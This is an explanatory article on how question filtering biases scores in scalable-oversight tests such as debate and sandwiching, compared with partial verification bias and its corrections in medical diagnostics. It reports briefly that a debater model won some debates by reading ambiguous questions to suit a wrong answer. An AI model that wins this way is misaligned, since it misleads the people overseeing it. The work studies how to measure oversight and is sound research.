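# Partial verification bias in AI oversight tests whose questions are filtered by expert agreement

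## How questions are chosen for tests of AI oversight

Partial verification bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when investigators establish the truth for only some of the cases they tested, and those cases differ from the rest. In medicine, for example, if doctors order biopsies mainly for patients with a positive scan, the results from the biopsied patients give a distorted picture of how well the scan works. Tests of AI oversight may have a similar problem. They need questions with known answers, and researchers often get them by keeping only the questions on which experts agree, or only those that non-experts get wrong. The researchers then use the score on this retained set to estimate the score on the target distribution, which is the full range of questions they want to measure performance on.

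These tests are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, so a person who cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one will reward both. The most tested remedy is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

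### Sandwiching

Any such remedy is hard to test, because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model already does better than a typical person but worse than a specialist. Non-specialists then try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the specialists, who only score the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) repeats Cotra's example of medical advice, in which people without clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature, and clinicians can then grade the answers. If a method succeeds under these conditions, there is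 some reason to expect it to work later, when no specialist is good enough to do the grading.

The non-specialist in this design is the overseer, a person or weaker model that must judge answers it could not reliably produce alone. The expert is someone with the knowledge or access needed to answer the question. In several experiments, the expert is simply a person who has read a story that the overseer has not seen. Many experiments score answers without experts, using a key, which is the answer recorded as correct and may be wrong. Bowman and colleagues treat this as a relaxation of the original design and note that, without experts taking part, they cannot easily measure the best performance an expert could have got from the model. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users with little knowledge of software development direct a model, and experts judge how close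 the product comes to what the users wanted.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and an answer key. Experts match the key on 90 questions, overseers working alone on 50, and overseers who can question the model on 70. The oversight gap is expert accuracy minus overseer accuracy on the same questions. Without assistance, the gap is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points. The uplift is overseer accuracy with assistance minus overseer accuracy without it, or 70 − 50 = 20 points. The share of the gap closed is the uplift divided by the unaided gap, 20/40, or one half.

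Experiments seldom get all of these numbers from the same questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, participants in a study by Bowman and colleagues scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the help of a chat model, an uplift of 18.2 points. If experts score 90%, that uplift closes about 55% of the 32.8-point gap between unaided participants and experts. But the 90% is what the makers of MMLU hypothesised a committee of experts would score, and the participants answered one random sample of 100 questions alone and a different sample with the model.

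### QuALITY and its two rules

Several of the best-known debate experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that run to about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers hired 22 writers, gave each text to two of them, and asked each writer for ten questions with four answer options. A pool of 45 crowdworkers then served as validators, whose answers decided which questions stayed. For every question, five validators had 45 seconds with the text, enough to skim it or search for a keyword. Three others, or five for the development and test portions, read the whole text without a time limit. They answered the question and also said whether it had a single best answer.

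Pang and colleagues kept a question if one answer won more than half of the votes, counting the writer's own answer as a vote, and most of the untimed readers rated the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed. The winning answer became the key, and it differed from the writer's answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions. With three readers and a writer, three votes out of four were enough, so a question could stay even if one untimed reader had chosen another answer.

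The timed readers affected only a question's label, not whether it stayed in the set. Pang and colleagues labelled a question HARD if most of the timed readers got it wrong. They gave this label to 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of those kept. The timed readers' average accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5% in the first round of collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways of searching. A question of the same difficulty was therefore more likely to be labelled HARD early in the project than late.

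Both rules had also influenced the questions before anyone applied them. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question if the untimed readers found it clear and confirmed its answer, and most timed readers got it wrong. When an untimed reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, the team assumed the reader had misunderstood it, asked for a new annotation, and in nearly all cases replaced the old one. These replacements removed some disagreement from the data before the vote that was supposed to detect it.

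### Two kinds of filter

An expert-agreement filter removes disputed questions by keeping a question only if the validating experts give the same answer. A non-expert-failure filter removes easy questions by keeping a question only if most non-expert validators get it wrong. QuALITY as a whole has only a loose expert-agreement filter, which requires a majority rather than unanimity. Using only its HARD questions adds a non-expert-failure filter.

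In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who had read a story debated questions about it before a judge who had not. The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY and covered public-domain science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. The study used only those that untimed readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. The paper describes HARD questions as those that all untimed readers answered correctly, which is stricter than QuALITY's own rule. If the study used the HARD labels as published, it could have included questions on which an untimed reader disagreed with the accepted answer.

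Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar debates between AI models and spelled out their selection in full. A question about a Gutenberg story had to meet five conditions:

- All untimed readers chose the correct answer.
- Fewer than half of the timed readers chose it.
- All untimed readers agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous.
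- The untimed readers' average rating of the context required was at least 1.5, on a scale where 1 means a sentence or two and 4 means most or all of the text.
- The writer's answer matched the key.

Both studies drew questions from QuALITY's training portion, which has three readers per question, and its development portion, which has five. Five readers are less likely than three to be unanimous. The average untimed reader matched the answer key 91.2% of the time. If readers erred independently, all three would match it on about 76% of questions and all five on about 63%. In practice, readers tend to err on the same questions, which would narrow the difference, but questions from the training portion were still more likely to pass.

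Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, cut the four options for each question to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, which raises the expected score from guessing from 25% to 50%. After applying the five conditions, they read through the questions for the human experiments and removed those that no longer made sense with two options, such as ones with the answer "all of the above". Each human judge could also see only one question per story, which left 200 usable questions. The training and development portions of QuALITY contain 204 Gutenberg stories in total, so this limit probably did more to set that number than the five conditions did. Model judges do not remember earlier questions, and for them the team used 400 questions from the training portion and 291 from the development portion.

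The non-expert validators in these studies are separate from the overseers and do a different task. A validator had 45 seconds with the text and four options to choose from. The judge of a debate has two options and sees only the passages of the text that the debaters quote. HARD therefore selects for questions that are hard to answer from a hurried search, which is only loosely related to how well a judge will do after listening to an argument.

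GPQA is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, specialists wrote its 448 questions, and people who hold or are pursuing doctorates in the relevant fields answered them as expert validators. Highly skilled non-expert validators also answered them, spending more than 30 minutes on average per question with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset consists of the 198 questions (44%) that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators answered incorrectly. Khan and colleagues also tried debate on GPQA, and their impression was that their models lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively about it.

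| Question set | Expert-agreement filter | Non-expert-failure filter | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, whole set | Majority for one answer; majority say answerable | None | 6,737 of 7,620 |
| QuALITY, HARD | As for the whole set | Most 45-second readers wrong | 3,360 of the 6,737 |
| Michael and colleagues | All untimed readers right, by their description | As for HARD | HARD questions on Gutenberg stories that need wider context |
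| Khan and colleagues | All untimed readers right; all say answerable | Fewer than half of 45-second readers right | 200 for human judges; 691 for model judges |
| GPQA Diamond | Both experts right | Most non-experts wrong | 198 of 448 |

When a test keeps only the questions that all its validators answered correctly, their score on those questions doesn't measure their accuracy. Both experts are right on every Diamond question because any question that either got wrong was excluded. To learn how well experts do on the retained questions, researchers need raters whose answers played no part in choosing them. Pang and colleagues recruited three new readers for each of 367 questions, and the readers' majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues had no human experts answer their questions. They used the corresponding figure for HARD, 89%, which they expected to be too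 low for their more strictly chosen set.

Dropping people can have much the same effect as dropping questions. Bowman and colleagues drew their 100 questions per task at random, but they removed one of the five participants on each task because that person, working alone, did far better than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU) and better than the model. Keeping such people would have broken the assumption that overseers lack something the model can supply. The team acknowledges a "real but unavoidable selection effect", since the removal makes it harder to observe cases where assistance does not help. Random sampling also does not undo earlier filtering. Their second task used QuALITY, which already excluded the 883 rejected questions.

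### Selection in studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies often adopt these filters from earlier ones. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolve debating strategies for AI models on HARD questions and cite Khan and colleagues for the choice. Their training and test sets each contain 3 to 100 questions.

AI models can also do the validating. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of AI judgement in long tasks, used four models, each of which had to pick the labelled one of two candidates. Its "undecidable" filter keeps a question only if every model picks the labelled candidate, which is the strictest form of expert-agreement filter. Its "trivial" filter targets questions that the models can answer from the two candidates alone, so it resembles a non-expert-failure filter. The paper reports scores before and after selection for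 one category, parallel engineering. Given only the candidates, the models picked the labelled one on 76% to 86% of the proposed questions and 35% to 64% of the released ones. The average fell from 82% to 53%, which is close to chance. Reviewers later supported the label in 170 of 172 judgements, excluding responses without a clear preference.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reverses the expert-agreement filter. Two AI models act as the experts and answer each question independently, and the experiment keeps only the questions on which they disagree, so that the judge has a real dispute to settle. This rule also limits the experts' average accuracy on the retained questions to 50%, because at most one of two different answers can be right.

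Other studies choose questions according to whether the supervised model answers them correctly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with a chat model to consult. In the first study, each participant received four questions from a pool of 192, chosen so that the model's direct answer was correct on exactly three. In the second, participants worked through 48 questions that experts had written or helped to adapt, and whose answers experts had verified. The model was again right on 75%. A participant who always defers to the model scores 75% in either study, so overseers must score higher to show that they add anything.

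Some researchers don't use validators. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 items by hand, ten on each of ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know about. Choosing obscure topics partly replaces a non-expert-failure filter, but it happens before anyone has answered a question. The team also balanced the overseers so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

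When a computer can check the answers, experts don't need to agree on them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with test cases, and visual puzzles with a hidden target grid. They sampled 1,000 programming problems and kept 976 after removing those that timed out. They also left out questions that repeatedly exceeded model providers' output limits, fewer than 5% of any dataset, and compared methods only on questions where every method produced a valid result. They were more selective about benchmarks, rejecting most of the available ones because models had nearly mastered them or because their answer keys contained too many errors.

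## Partial verification in medical testing and the Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers measure how well a test detects a disease by comparing its results with a reference standard, the procedure they take as showing whether a patient has the disease. They call the test being measured the index test. When a biopsy follows a scan, the scan is the index test and the biopsy is the reference standard. In an oversight test, the overseer's answer corresponds to the index test, the answer key to the reference standard, and a discarded question to a patient who never received the reference standard.

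Researchers usually describe an index test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Ideally, they apply the reference standard to everyone who took the index test. In partial verification, they apply it to only some of those people.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, explains that there are often good reasons for this. If a scan for spreading cancer shows no suspicious spots, a surgeon has nowhere to take a biopsy from. Angiography, an invasive way of imaging blood vessels, is the best method for detecting a clot in the lung, but doctors now consider it unethical for patients at low risk. Other gaps have no recorded explanation. In one study of early detection of prostate cancer, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for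 a biopsy, but 54 of the 145 never had one.

The problem has several names. Alonzo's *Verification Bias* (2014) traces the term "work-up bias" to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, and "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, who also worked out how to correct the bias.

### What partial verification does to the numbers

Suppose 1,000 patients take an index test, and 200 test positive. Doctors apply the reference standard to 180 of those 200 patients, but to only 80 of the 800 who tested negative. They find the disease in 90 of the 180 and 4 of the 80.

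| | Tested positive | Tested negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Verified patients | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Verified, with the disease | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Verified, without the disease | 90 | 76 | 166 |

The simplest analysis, called complete case analysis, uses only the verified patients. Of the 94 with the disease, 90 tested positive, so sensitivity is 90/94, or 95.7%. Of the 166 without it, 76 tested negative, so specificity is 76/166, or 45.8%. On these figures, the test finds almost every case but gives a false alarm for more than half of people without the disease.

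Both figures are misleading because doctors verified 90% of the patients who tested positive and only 10% of those who tested negative. Most patients who had the disease but tested negative never had the verifying procedure, so the calculation leaves them out and sensitivity looks too high. The calculation also leaves out most of the healthy patients who correctly tested negative, so specificity looks too low.

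However, the disease rate within each test result can still be accurate. Half of the verified positive patients had the disease, as did 5% of the verified negative ones. If doctors chose whom to verify only by the test result, these rates should also hold, apart from chance, for the unverified patients. Alonzo illustrates this with a test that has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, in a population where 10% have the disease. When doctors verify all the positive patients and a tenth of the negative ones, the apparent sensitivity is 98% and the apparent specificity 47%. But the positive predictive value, the share of positive patients who have the disease, is 47% in both the full data and the verified data. The negative predictive value, the share of negative patients who do not have the disease, is 98% in both.

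### Deriving the correction

Begg and Greenes used the predictive values to work back to sensitivity and specificity. Let T be the test result (1 for positive, 0 for negative), D the disease (1 for present, 0 for absent) and V verification (1 for verified, 0 for not). Sensitivity is P(T=1 | D=1), the probability of a positive result given the disease. Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities, expresses it as:

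P(T=1 | D=1) = P(T=1) × P(D=1 | T=1) ÷ P(D=1)

The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who test positive and have the disease. The bottom is the share who have the disease whatever their result, so it adds those who test negative and have it:

P(D=1) = P(T=1) × P(D=1 | T=1) + P(T=0) × P(D=1 | T=0)

Researchers know P(T=1) and P(T=0), because every patient took the index test. They do not know P(D=1 | T=1) or P(D=1 | T=0) for all patients, so they use the disease rates among the verified patients with each result, P(D=1 | T=1, V=1) and P(D=1 | T=0, V=1). This substitution is valid if, among patients with the same test result, the doctors' choice of whom to verify did not depend on who had the disease.

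The formulas are simpler in terms of counts. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of patients who test positive and negative, verified or not. Let p₁ and p₀ be the disease rates among the verified patients in those two groups. Then:

Sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Specificity = n₀(1 − p₀) ÷ (n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁))

In the example, p₁ is 90/180, or 50%, and p₀ is 4/80, or 5%. Applying these rates to all 1,000 patients gives an estimated 100 people with the disease among the 200 who tested positive, and 40 among the 800 who tested negative. The test therefore found 100 of 140 cases, for a sensitivity of 71.4%. Of the 860 people without the disease, 760 tested negative, for a specificity of 88.4%.

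Oversight tests usually report overall accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, rather than either of these figures. The same correction applies to it. Among the verified patients, the test was right about 90 + 76 = 166 of 260, or 63.8%. Among all patients, it was right about an estimated 100 + 760 = 860 of 1,000, or 86%. The corrected figure is the average of the test's accuracy on positive results (50%) and negative results (95%), weighted by the number of patients with each result.

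### When the correction works

The correction depends on three conditions:

- Researchers know the index test's result for every patient, including those they did not verify. Otherwise they cannot calculate n₁ and n₀.
- Among patients with the same recorded information, verification is independent of the disease.
- Every recorded group has some chance of verification. If doctors verify nobody who tested negative, there is no disease rate for that group, and p₀ is undefined.

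Whether an oversight test can meet these conditions is a matter of dispute, but medical studies can also struggle to meet them.

When doctors verify almost nobody in a group, the Begg–Greenes correction can depend on a single patient. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 men who each had a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan for prostate cancer. The study recommended a biopsy to any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had found a lesion on his scan. The formula applies his result to the other 220, so it estimates that either all of them had significant cancer or none did. The correction left sensitivity about the same, so his biopsy presumably found no significant cancer.

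Day and colleagues recommend verifying a random share of the patients who test negative. This gives every patient some chance of verification, and the random choice makes verification independent of the disease. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a cervical cancer study that did this. It gave a closer examination with biopsies to a random subset of the women whose visual inspection showed nothing abnormal. Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn that no formula exists for choosing the size of such a sample in advance, so researchers must make sure it will include enough people with the disease.

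Sometimes no one in a group can be verified. If a breast ultrasound shows no lesion, for instance, there is nothing to biopsy. Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise using another measure of the disease for these patients, often clinical follow-up, and reporting predictive values separately for each test result. If the alternative measure is less accurate than the preferred one, pooling the two can increase the bias that the alternative was meant to remove.

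### Three ways for data to be missing

Statisticians treat an unverified patient's disease status as missing data, and they distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing.

Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of verification does not depend on anything about the patient, recorded or unrecorded. Naaktgeboren and colleagues give the example of a malaria study that lost a few blood samples before anyone could examine them. Analyzing only the verified patients is then less precise than analyzing all patients, but it is not biased.

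Data are *missing at random* if the chance of verification may depend on recorded information but, given that information, does not depend on the disease. In symbols, P(V=1 | T, X, D) = P(V=1 | T, X), where X is recorded information other than the test result, such as age and symptoms. Verification can still be highly selective. In the example of 1,000 patients, data could be missing at random even though patients who tested positive were nine times as likely to be verified as those who tested negative. The Begg–Greenes correction requires data to be missing at random.

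Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of verification depends on disease status even after accounting for the recorded information. Suppose doctors often order biopsies for patients who test negative but look unwell, and don't record why. Verified negative patients will then be more likely to have the disease than unverified ones, and the correction will overestimate how many cases the test missed.

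Alonzo describes Zhou's 1993 extension of the correction for data that are missing not at random. The extension requires researchers to know how many times as likely doctors are to verify a diseased patient as a healthy one with the same test result. If, among the 800 negative patients in the example, those with the disease were twice as likely to be verified, the estimate of missed cases would fall from 40 to about 21, and sensitivity would rise from 71.4% to 83.0%. If they were half as likely to be verified, sensitivity would be 56.8%. Without any assumption about the 740 unverified patients, sensitivity could be from 11% to 96%.

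The study's data cannot show which figure is right. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out, researchers can't check whether verification depended on unrecorded information. They can work out how much their estimates would change under different assumptions.

Some researchers try to estimate how verification depends on disease, using one regression model for the disease, one for the test result and one for verification. If the disease helps to predict verification in the fitted model, that is evidence that the data are missing not at random. But this check is reliable only if the regression models are sound, and Alonzo notes that the approach requires either several index tests or other information about the patients.

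*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) is a tutorial that uses data on 2,688 people who had a scan for heart disease. Only 471 of them had angiography, the reference standard. The uncorrected sensitivity was 97.5%, the Begg–Greenes estimate was 81.9%, and a model for data missing not at random gave 71.2%. That model used a single index test and no other patient information, so there is little reason to trust its figure over the Begg–Greenes one. It also implies that about 74% of the unverified patients with positive scans had heart disease, compared with 46% of the verified ones, which would mean that doctors sent the healthier patients for an invasive test.

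### Weighting and imputation

Inverse probability weighting gives the same corrected figures. It weights each verified patient by the inverse of their chance of being verified. In the example, doctors verified 180 of 200 positive patients, so each verified patient counts as 200/180, or 1.11 patients. They verified 80 of 800 negative patients, so each verified patient counts as 10. The 90 verified positive patients with the disease then represent 100 people, and the 4 verified negative patients with the disease represent 40. Sensitivity is again 100/140, or 71.4%.

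Begg and Greenes' method and weighting give identical answers when the index test has two possible results and the calculation uses no other information. They start to differ when verification also depends on age, symptoms or other tests. Begg and Greenes' method then needs a disease rate for every combination of these factors, and some combinations may contain few verified patients or none. Weighting instead needs a model of who gets verified, and researchers may know more about that than about disease rates, especially if they designed the verification. Alonzo also describes "doubly robust" methods, which use both a model of the disease and a model of verification. In large samples, these methods give the right answer if either model is correct, although they still require data to be missing at random.

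Multiple imputation fills in the missing disease statuses instead. Its steps are:

1. Use the verified patients to fit a model that predicts the disease from the test result and other recorded information.
2. For each unverified patient, draw a disease status at random from the model's predictions, allowing for uncertainty in the model itself.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity as if every patient had been verified.
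4. Repeat the process many times and average the results.

The spread between the repetitions shows how much uncertainty comes from the missing data, and the final confidence interval accounts for it. Arifin and Yusof's tutorial uses 85 repetitions for the heart data because about 82% of the patients were unverified, and a common rule of thumb bases the number of repetitions on that percentage. The resulting sensitivity estimate was 80.3%, close to the Begg–Greenes figure.

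Harel and Zhou proposed multiple imputation for this purpose in 2006 and concluded that it outperformed Begg and Greenes' correction. De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008) re-analyzed the comparison in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*. They found computational errors in it and similar results from the two methods in simple cases.

De Groot's group later ran simulations on the records of 1,292 patients from a study of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. They deleted reference results according to various rules and tested how well each method recovered the original figures. Alonzo reports that the two methods gave similar results when the rule was simple, and that the group recommended multiple imputation when the rule was complicated or unknown. Day and colleagues also recommend imputation when verification depends on several tests, because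 extending Begg and Greenes' method to all the combinations takes a lot of computation.

Imputation can do worse than the Begg–Greenes correction when the disease is rare and the study is small. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, simulated studies in which doctors verified 80% of positive patients and 40% of negative ones. In studies of 200 patients, with a true sensitivity of 90% and a disease rate of 10%, sensitivity estimates averaged about 83% with Begg–Greenes and 79% with imputation. Part of this shortfall arose because Arifin and Yusof discarded any simulated study in which one of the four combinations of test result and disease was empty, which removed the studies in which the test missed nobody. Even estimates from complete data therefore averaged only 87.5%. With 1,000 patients, the Begg–Greenes estimates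 averaged 90% and imputation about 89%. Weighting matched the Begg–Greenes results to three decimal places in every setting.

The paper's own method draws new samples from the verified patients, choosing each patient with a probability proportional to their weight. Each new sample is as large as the original study, so researchers can analyse it with ordinary methods, as if every patient had been verified. An earlier version, from *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022), drew only as many patients as doctors had verified, and its estimates were less precise. The new version's estimates still usually vary more than those from Begg and Greenes' formula, so its main benefit is convenience.

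### What the correction does to real studies

The size of the correction varies greatly between studies. The table gives uncorrected figures followed by Begg–Greenes estimates.

| Index test | Verified | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress echocardiography for heart disease | 78 of 487 | 74.1% → 24.0% | 65.0% → 94.4% | Alonzo |
| SPECT thallium scan for heart disease | 471 of 2,688 | 97.5% → 81.9% | 14.4% → 59.2% | Arifin and Yusof, tutorial |
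| Liver scan for cancer | 344 of 650 | 89.5% → 83.6% | 62.8% → 73.8% | Arifin and Yusof, resampling paper |
| Light-based breast examination for cancer | 88 of 900 | 78.8% → 29.2% | 80.0% → 97.3% | Arifin and Yusof, resampling paper |

The Begg–Greenes correction can be large and still inaccurate. In the echocardiography study, 28 patients with negative results had angiography, and 15 of them had heart disease. The formula applies that rate to all 407 patients with negative results, which implies that the test missed about 218 cases. But only 7% of the negative patients had angiography, and doctors may well have chosen those who worried them for other reasons. If so, the true sensitivity is higher than the corrected 24%. Alonzo shows that the uncorrected figures cannot both be right, since no assignment of disease to the unverified patients could produce a sensitivity of 74.1% together with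 a specificity of 65.0%.

A breast cancer study lets us check the correction against other evidence. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) examined a test in which a doctor draws cells from a breast lump with a thin needle. The reference standard was histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Excluding unclear and insufficient samples, the test gave 842 positive and 771 negative results. Histology verified 804 of the positive results and found cancer in 803. It verified only 139 of the negative results and found cancer in 24.

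Sensitivity was 97% before correction. Begg and Greenes' method lowered it to 86%. The method applies the 17% cancer rate among the 139 verified negative samples to the 632 that histology did not verify, which implies about 109 missed cancers among the unverified samples. Multiple imputation, which also used the patient's age, the size of the lump and the imaging results, lowered sensitivity to 87%. Specificity stayed above 99% throughout.

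Doctors had followed 472 of those 632 lumps with breast imaging, usually for 18 months, and had found cancer in only one. At a rate of 17%, about 80 would have been cancerous. Follow-up is less reliable than histology (El Chamieh and colleagues assumed that it detects about 85% of cancers), but it is unlikely to have missed nearly all of them. More likely, doctors sent a negative sample for histology when something else about the patient suggested cancer, and the recorded information did not fully capture their reasons. In that case, data were missing not at random, and the true sensitivity is probably closer to 97% than to 86%. Begg and Greenes' method and imputation agree closely, but this doesn't count against that explanation, because both require data to be missing at random.

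Even when all the conditions hold, the correction may be too imprecise to be useful. In the 1,000-patient example, the estimate of 40 missed cases rests on 4 diseased patients found among the verified negatives. If doctors had found 3, the corrected sensitivity would have been 76.9% instead of 71.4%, and if they had found 5, it would have been 66.7%. The standard formula in Arifin and Yusof's tutorial gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. About 95% of the variance comes from the small number of these patients.

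Cronin and Vickers (2008) examine this instability in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In one published study of cervical cancer screening, 122 of 435 women had the reference examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the verified women with a negative result had the disease. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single verified woman with a negative result and the disease would have lowered it to 70%.

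They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease and doctors verified 10% of participants, mostly those with high test scores. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than one without it. The corrected estimates averaged 0.758, close to the true value of 0.75, but 95% of them fell between 0.577 and 0.860. A study that verified everyone could achieve similar precision with about 100 people.

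Verifying more people does not help unless they include enough of the people the test missed. When Cronin and Vickers raised the verification rate to 60% but verified almost nobody with a low score, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.552 and 0.819.

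## The case for filtering

Doctors can't turn patients away because a disease is hard to confirm, so the index test also has to work for patients who never receive the reference standard. Researchers who build oversight tests, however, can choose their questions. Most want to find out which ways of supervising an AI work best, and they can argue that disputed or trivial questions help little with that.

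### Errors in the key

An overseer's score depends on the key as well as on the overseer. Suppose the overseer chooses between two answers and is right with probability a, and the key is wrong on a share e of the questions. If the overseer's errors are unrelated to the key's, the expected score is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The second term is there because an overseer who makes a mistake on a miskeyed question gets credit for it. Now compare two protocols, meaning two procedures for supervising the AI, with true accuracies a₁ and a₂. The measured difference between them is:

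(a₁ − a₂)(1 − 2e)

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of questions, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 16. A question with two equally good answers is worse, because the key's choice between them is arbitrary and the question adds only noise.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found ambiguous questions in their own data. They read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. The other twelve used PrOntoQA, a benchmark of computer-generated logic puzzles whose answers follow from stated rules. The judge's faulty logic caused 11 of those 12 errors, and ambiguity caused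 none. The team also excluded MMLU's business ethics questions, as Khan and colleagues had done, because those questions lack clearly correct and incorrect answers.

This reasoning supports an expert-agreement filter only to the extent that disagreement is a sign of a bad question. Experts also disagree because a question is hard, and the filter removes those questions too. But keeping disputed questions makes it harder to guarantee that each has a well-defined answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* lists this as a limitation, since it uses only questions on which its two expert models disagree.

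### A gap to measure

Sandwiching needs questions that experts can answer and overseers can't, because no protocol can help overseers who already know the answers. Bowman and colleagues required that careful people do poorly on a task alone and much better with the model's help. To meet the first requirement with QuALITY, they gave participants five minutes per question, though reading the story would take 15 to 30 minutes.

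Michael and colleagues used obscure science-fiction stories because general knowledge is little help with their plots. Before hearing any argument, their judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Their final accuracy was 84%, and almost all of that improvement must have come from the debates.

Easy questions also waste judgements. In the same study, judges were right only 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and is on the right side half of the time. If the researchers had added an equal number of questions that every judge gets right, the scores would have been 92% for debate and 87% for consultancy, and detecting the smaller difference would have taken more than twice as many judgements. Collecting judgements can take a lot of annotators' time. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours.

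However, selecting questions because non-experts fail them widens the gap between experts and non-experts that the filter is meant to provide, which matters to anyone who quotes the size of that gap.

### Two answers worth defending

In the usual form of debate, the experimenter assigns each AI an answer, so one AI always has to defend a false one. Khan and colleagues found that models often failed to do so. Developers train chat models to be honest, and a model that could not build a convincing case for a wrong answer would often concede or point out the flaw in its own argument. If that happened every time, judges would score 100%, and researchers would learn nothing about debates in which both sides argue in earnest. Better prompts did not solve the problem, and rewording a small part of one prompt caused concessions on a further 3% of questions.

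They therefore recommended QuALITY over benchmarks such as MMLU. QuALITY's long stories contain plenty of quotes that can make a wrong answer look right, especially the option that readers marked as the most tempting. They also advised filtering for questions that readers rate as answerable, because otherwise the models may debate something that nobody can resolve.

These two requirements conflict. The most defensible wrong answers persuade some careful readers, and a filter that requires unanimity removes questions that have such answers. Unanimity also doesn't make the right answer easy to prove. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

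Newer designs need this kind of filter less. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposes its own solution and a second decides whether to agree. Wrong answers then come from the proposer's real mistakes, and no model has to defend a position it would not have chosen. Carro and colleagues kept assigned sides but told each debater to stick to one general view of the topic, so that the two models would not end up arguing the same position in different words.

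### Comparing protocols and estimating accuracy

Test builders can concede that their scores wouldn't hold on other questions and still defend their experiments as comparisons. "Overseers who use debate are right 88% of the time" is a claim about accuracy on the target distribution, while "overseers do better with debate than with consultancy" is a claim about two protocols. When both protocols are tested on the same questions, anything that makes those questions unusually clear or hard affects both scores, and much of that effect may cancel out in the difference.

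Two of the QuALITY experiments fit this pattern. Michael and colleagues, using human debaters, measured judge accuracy of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. Khan and colleagues, using AI debaters and different judges, measured 88% and 78%. Accuracy was 4 points higher in the second experiment, but debate led by 10 points in both. The equal leads may be partly luck, because Michael and colleagues found no difference between the protocols when GPT-4 replaced their human debaters.

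Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In their hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered over 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems correctly, so OpenTrust would score above 90% while providing no oversight.

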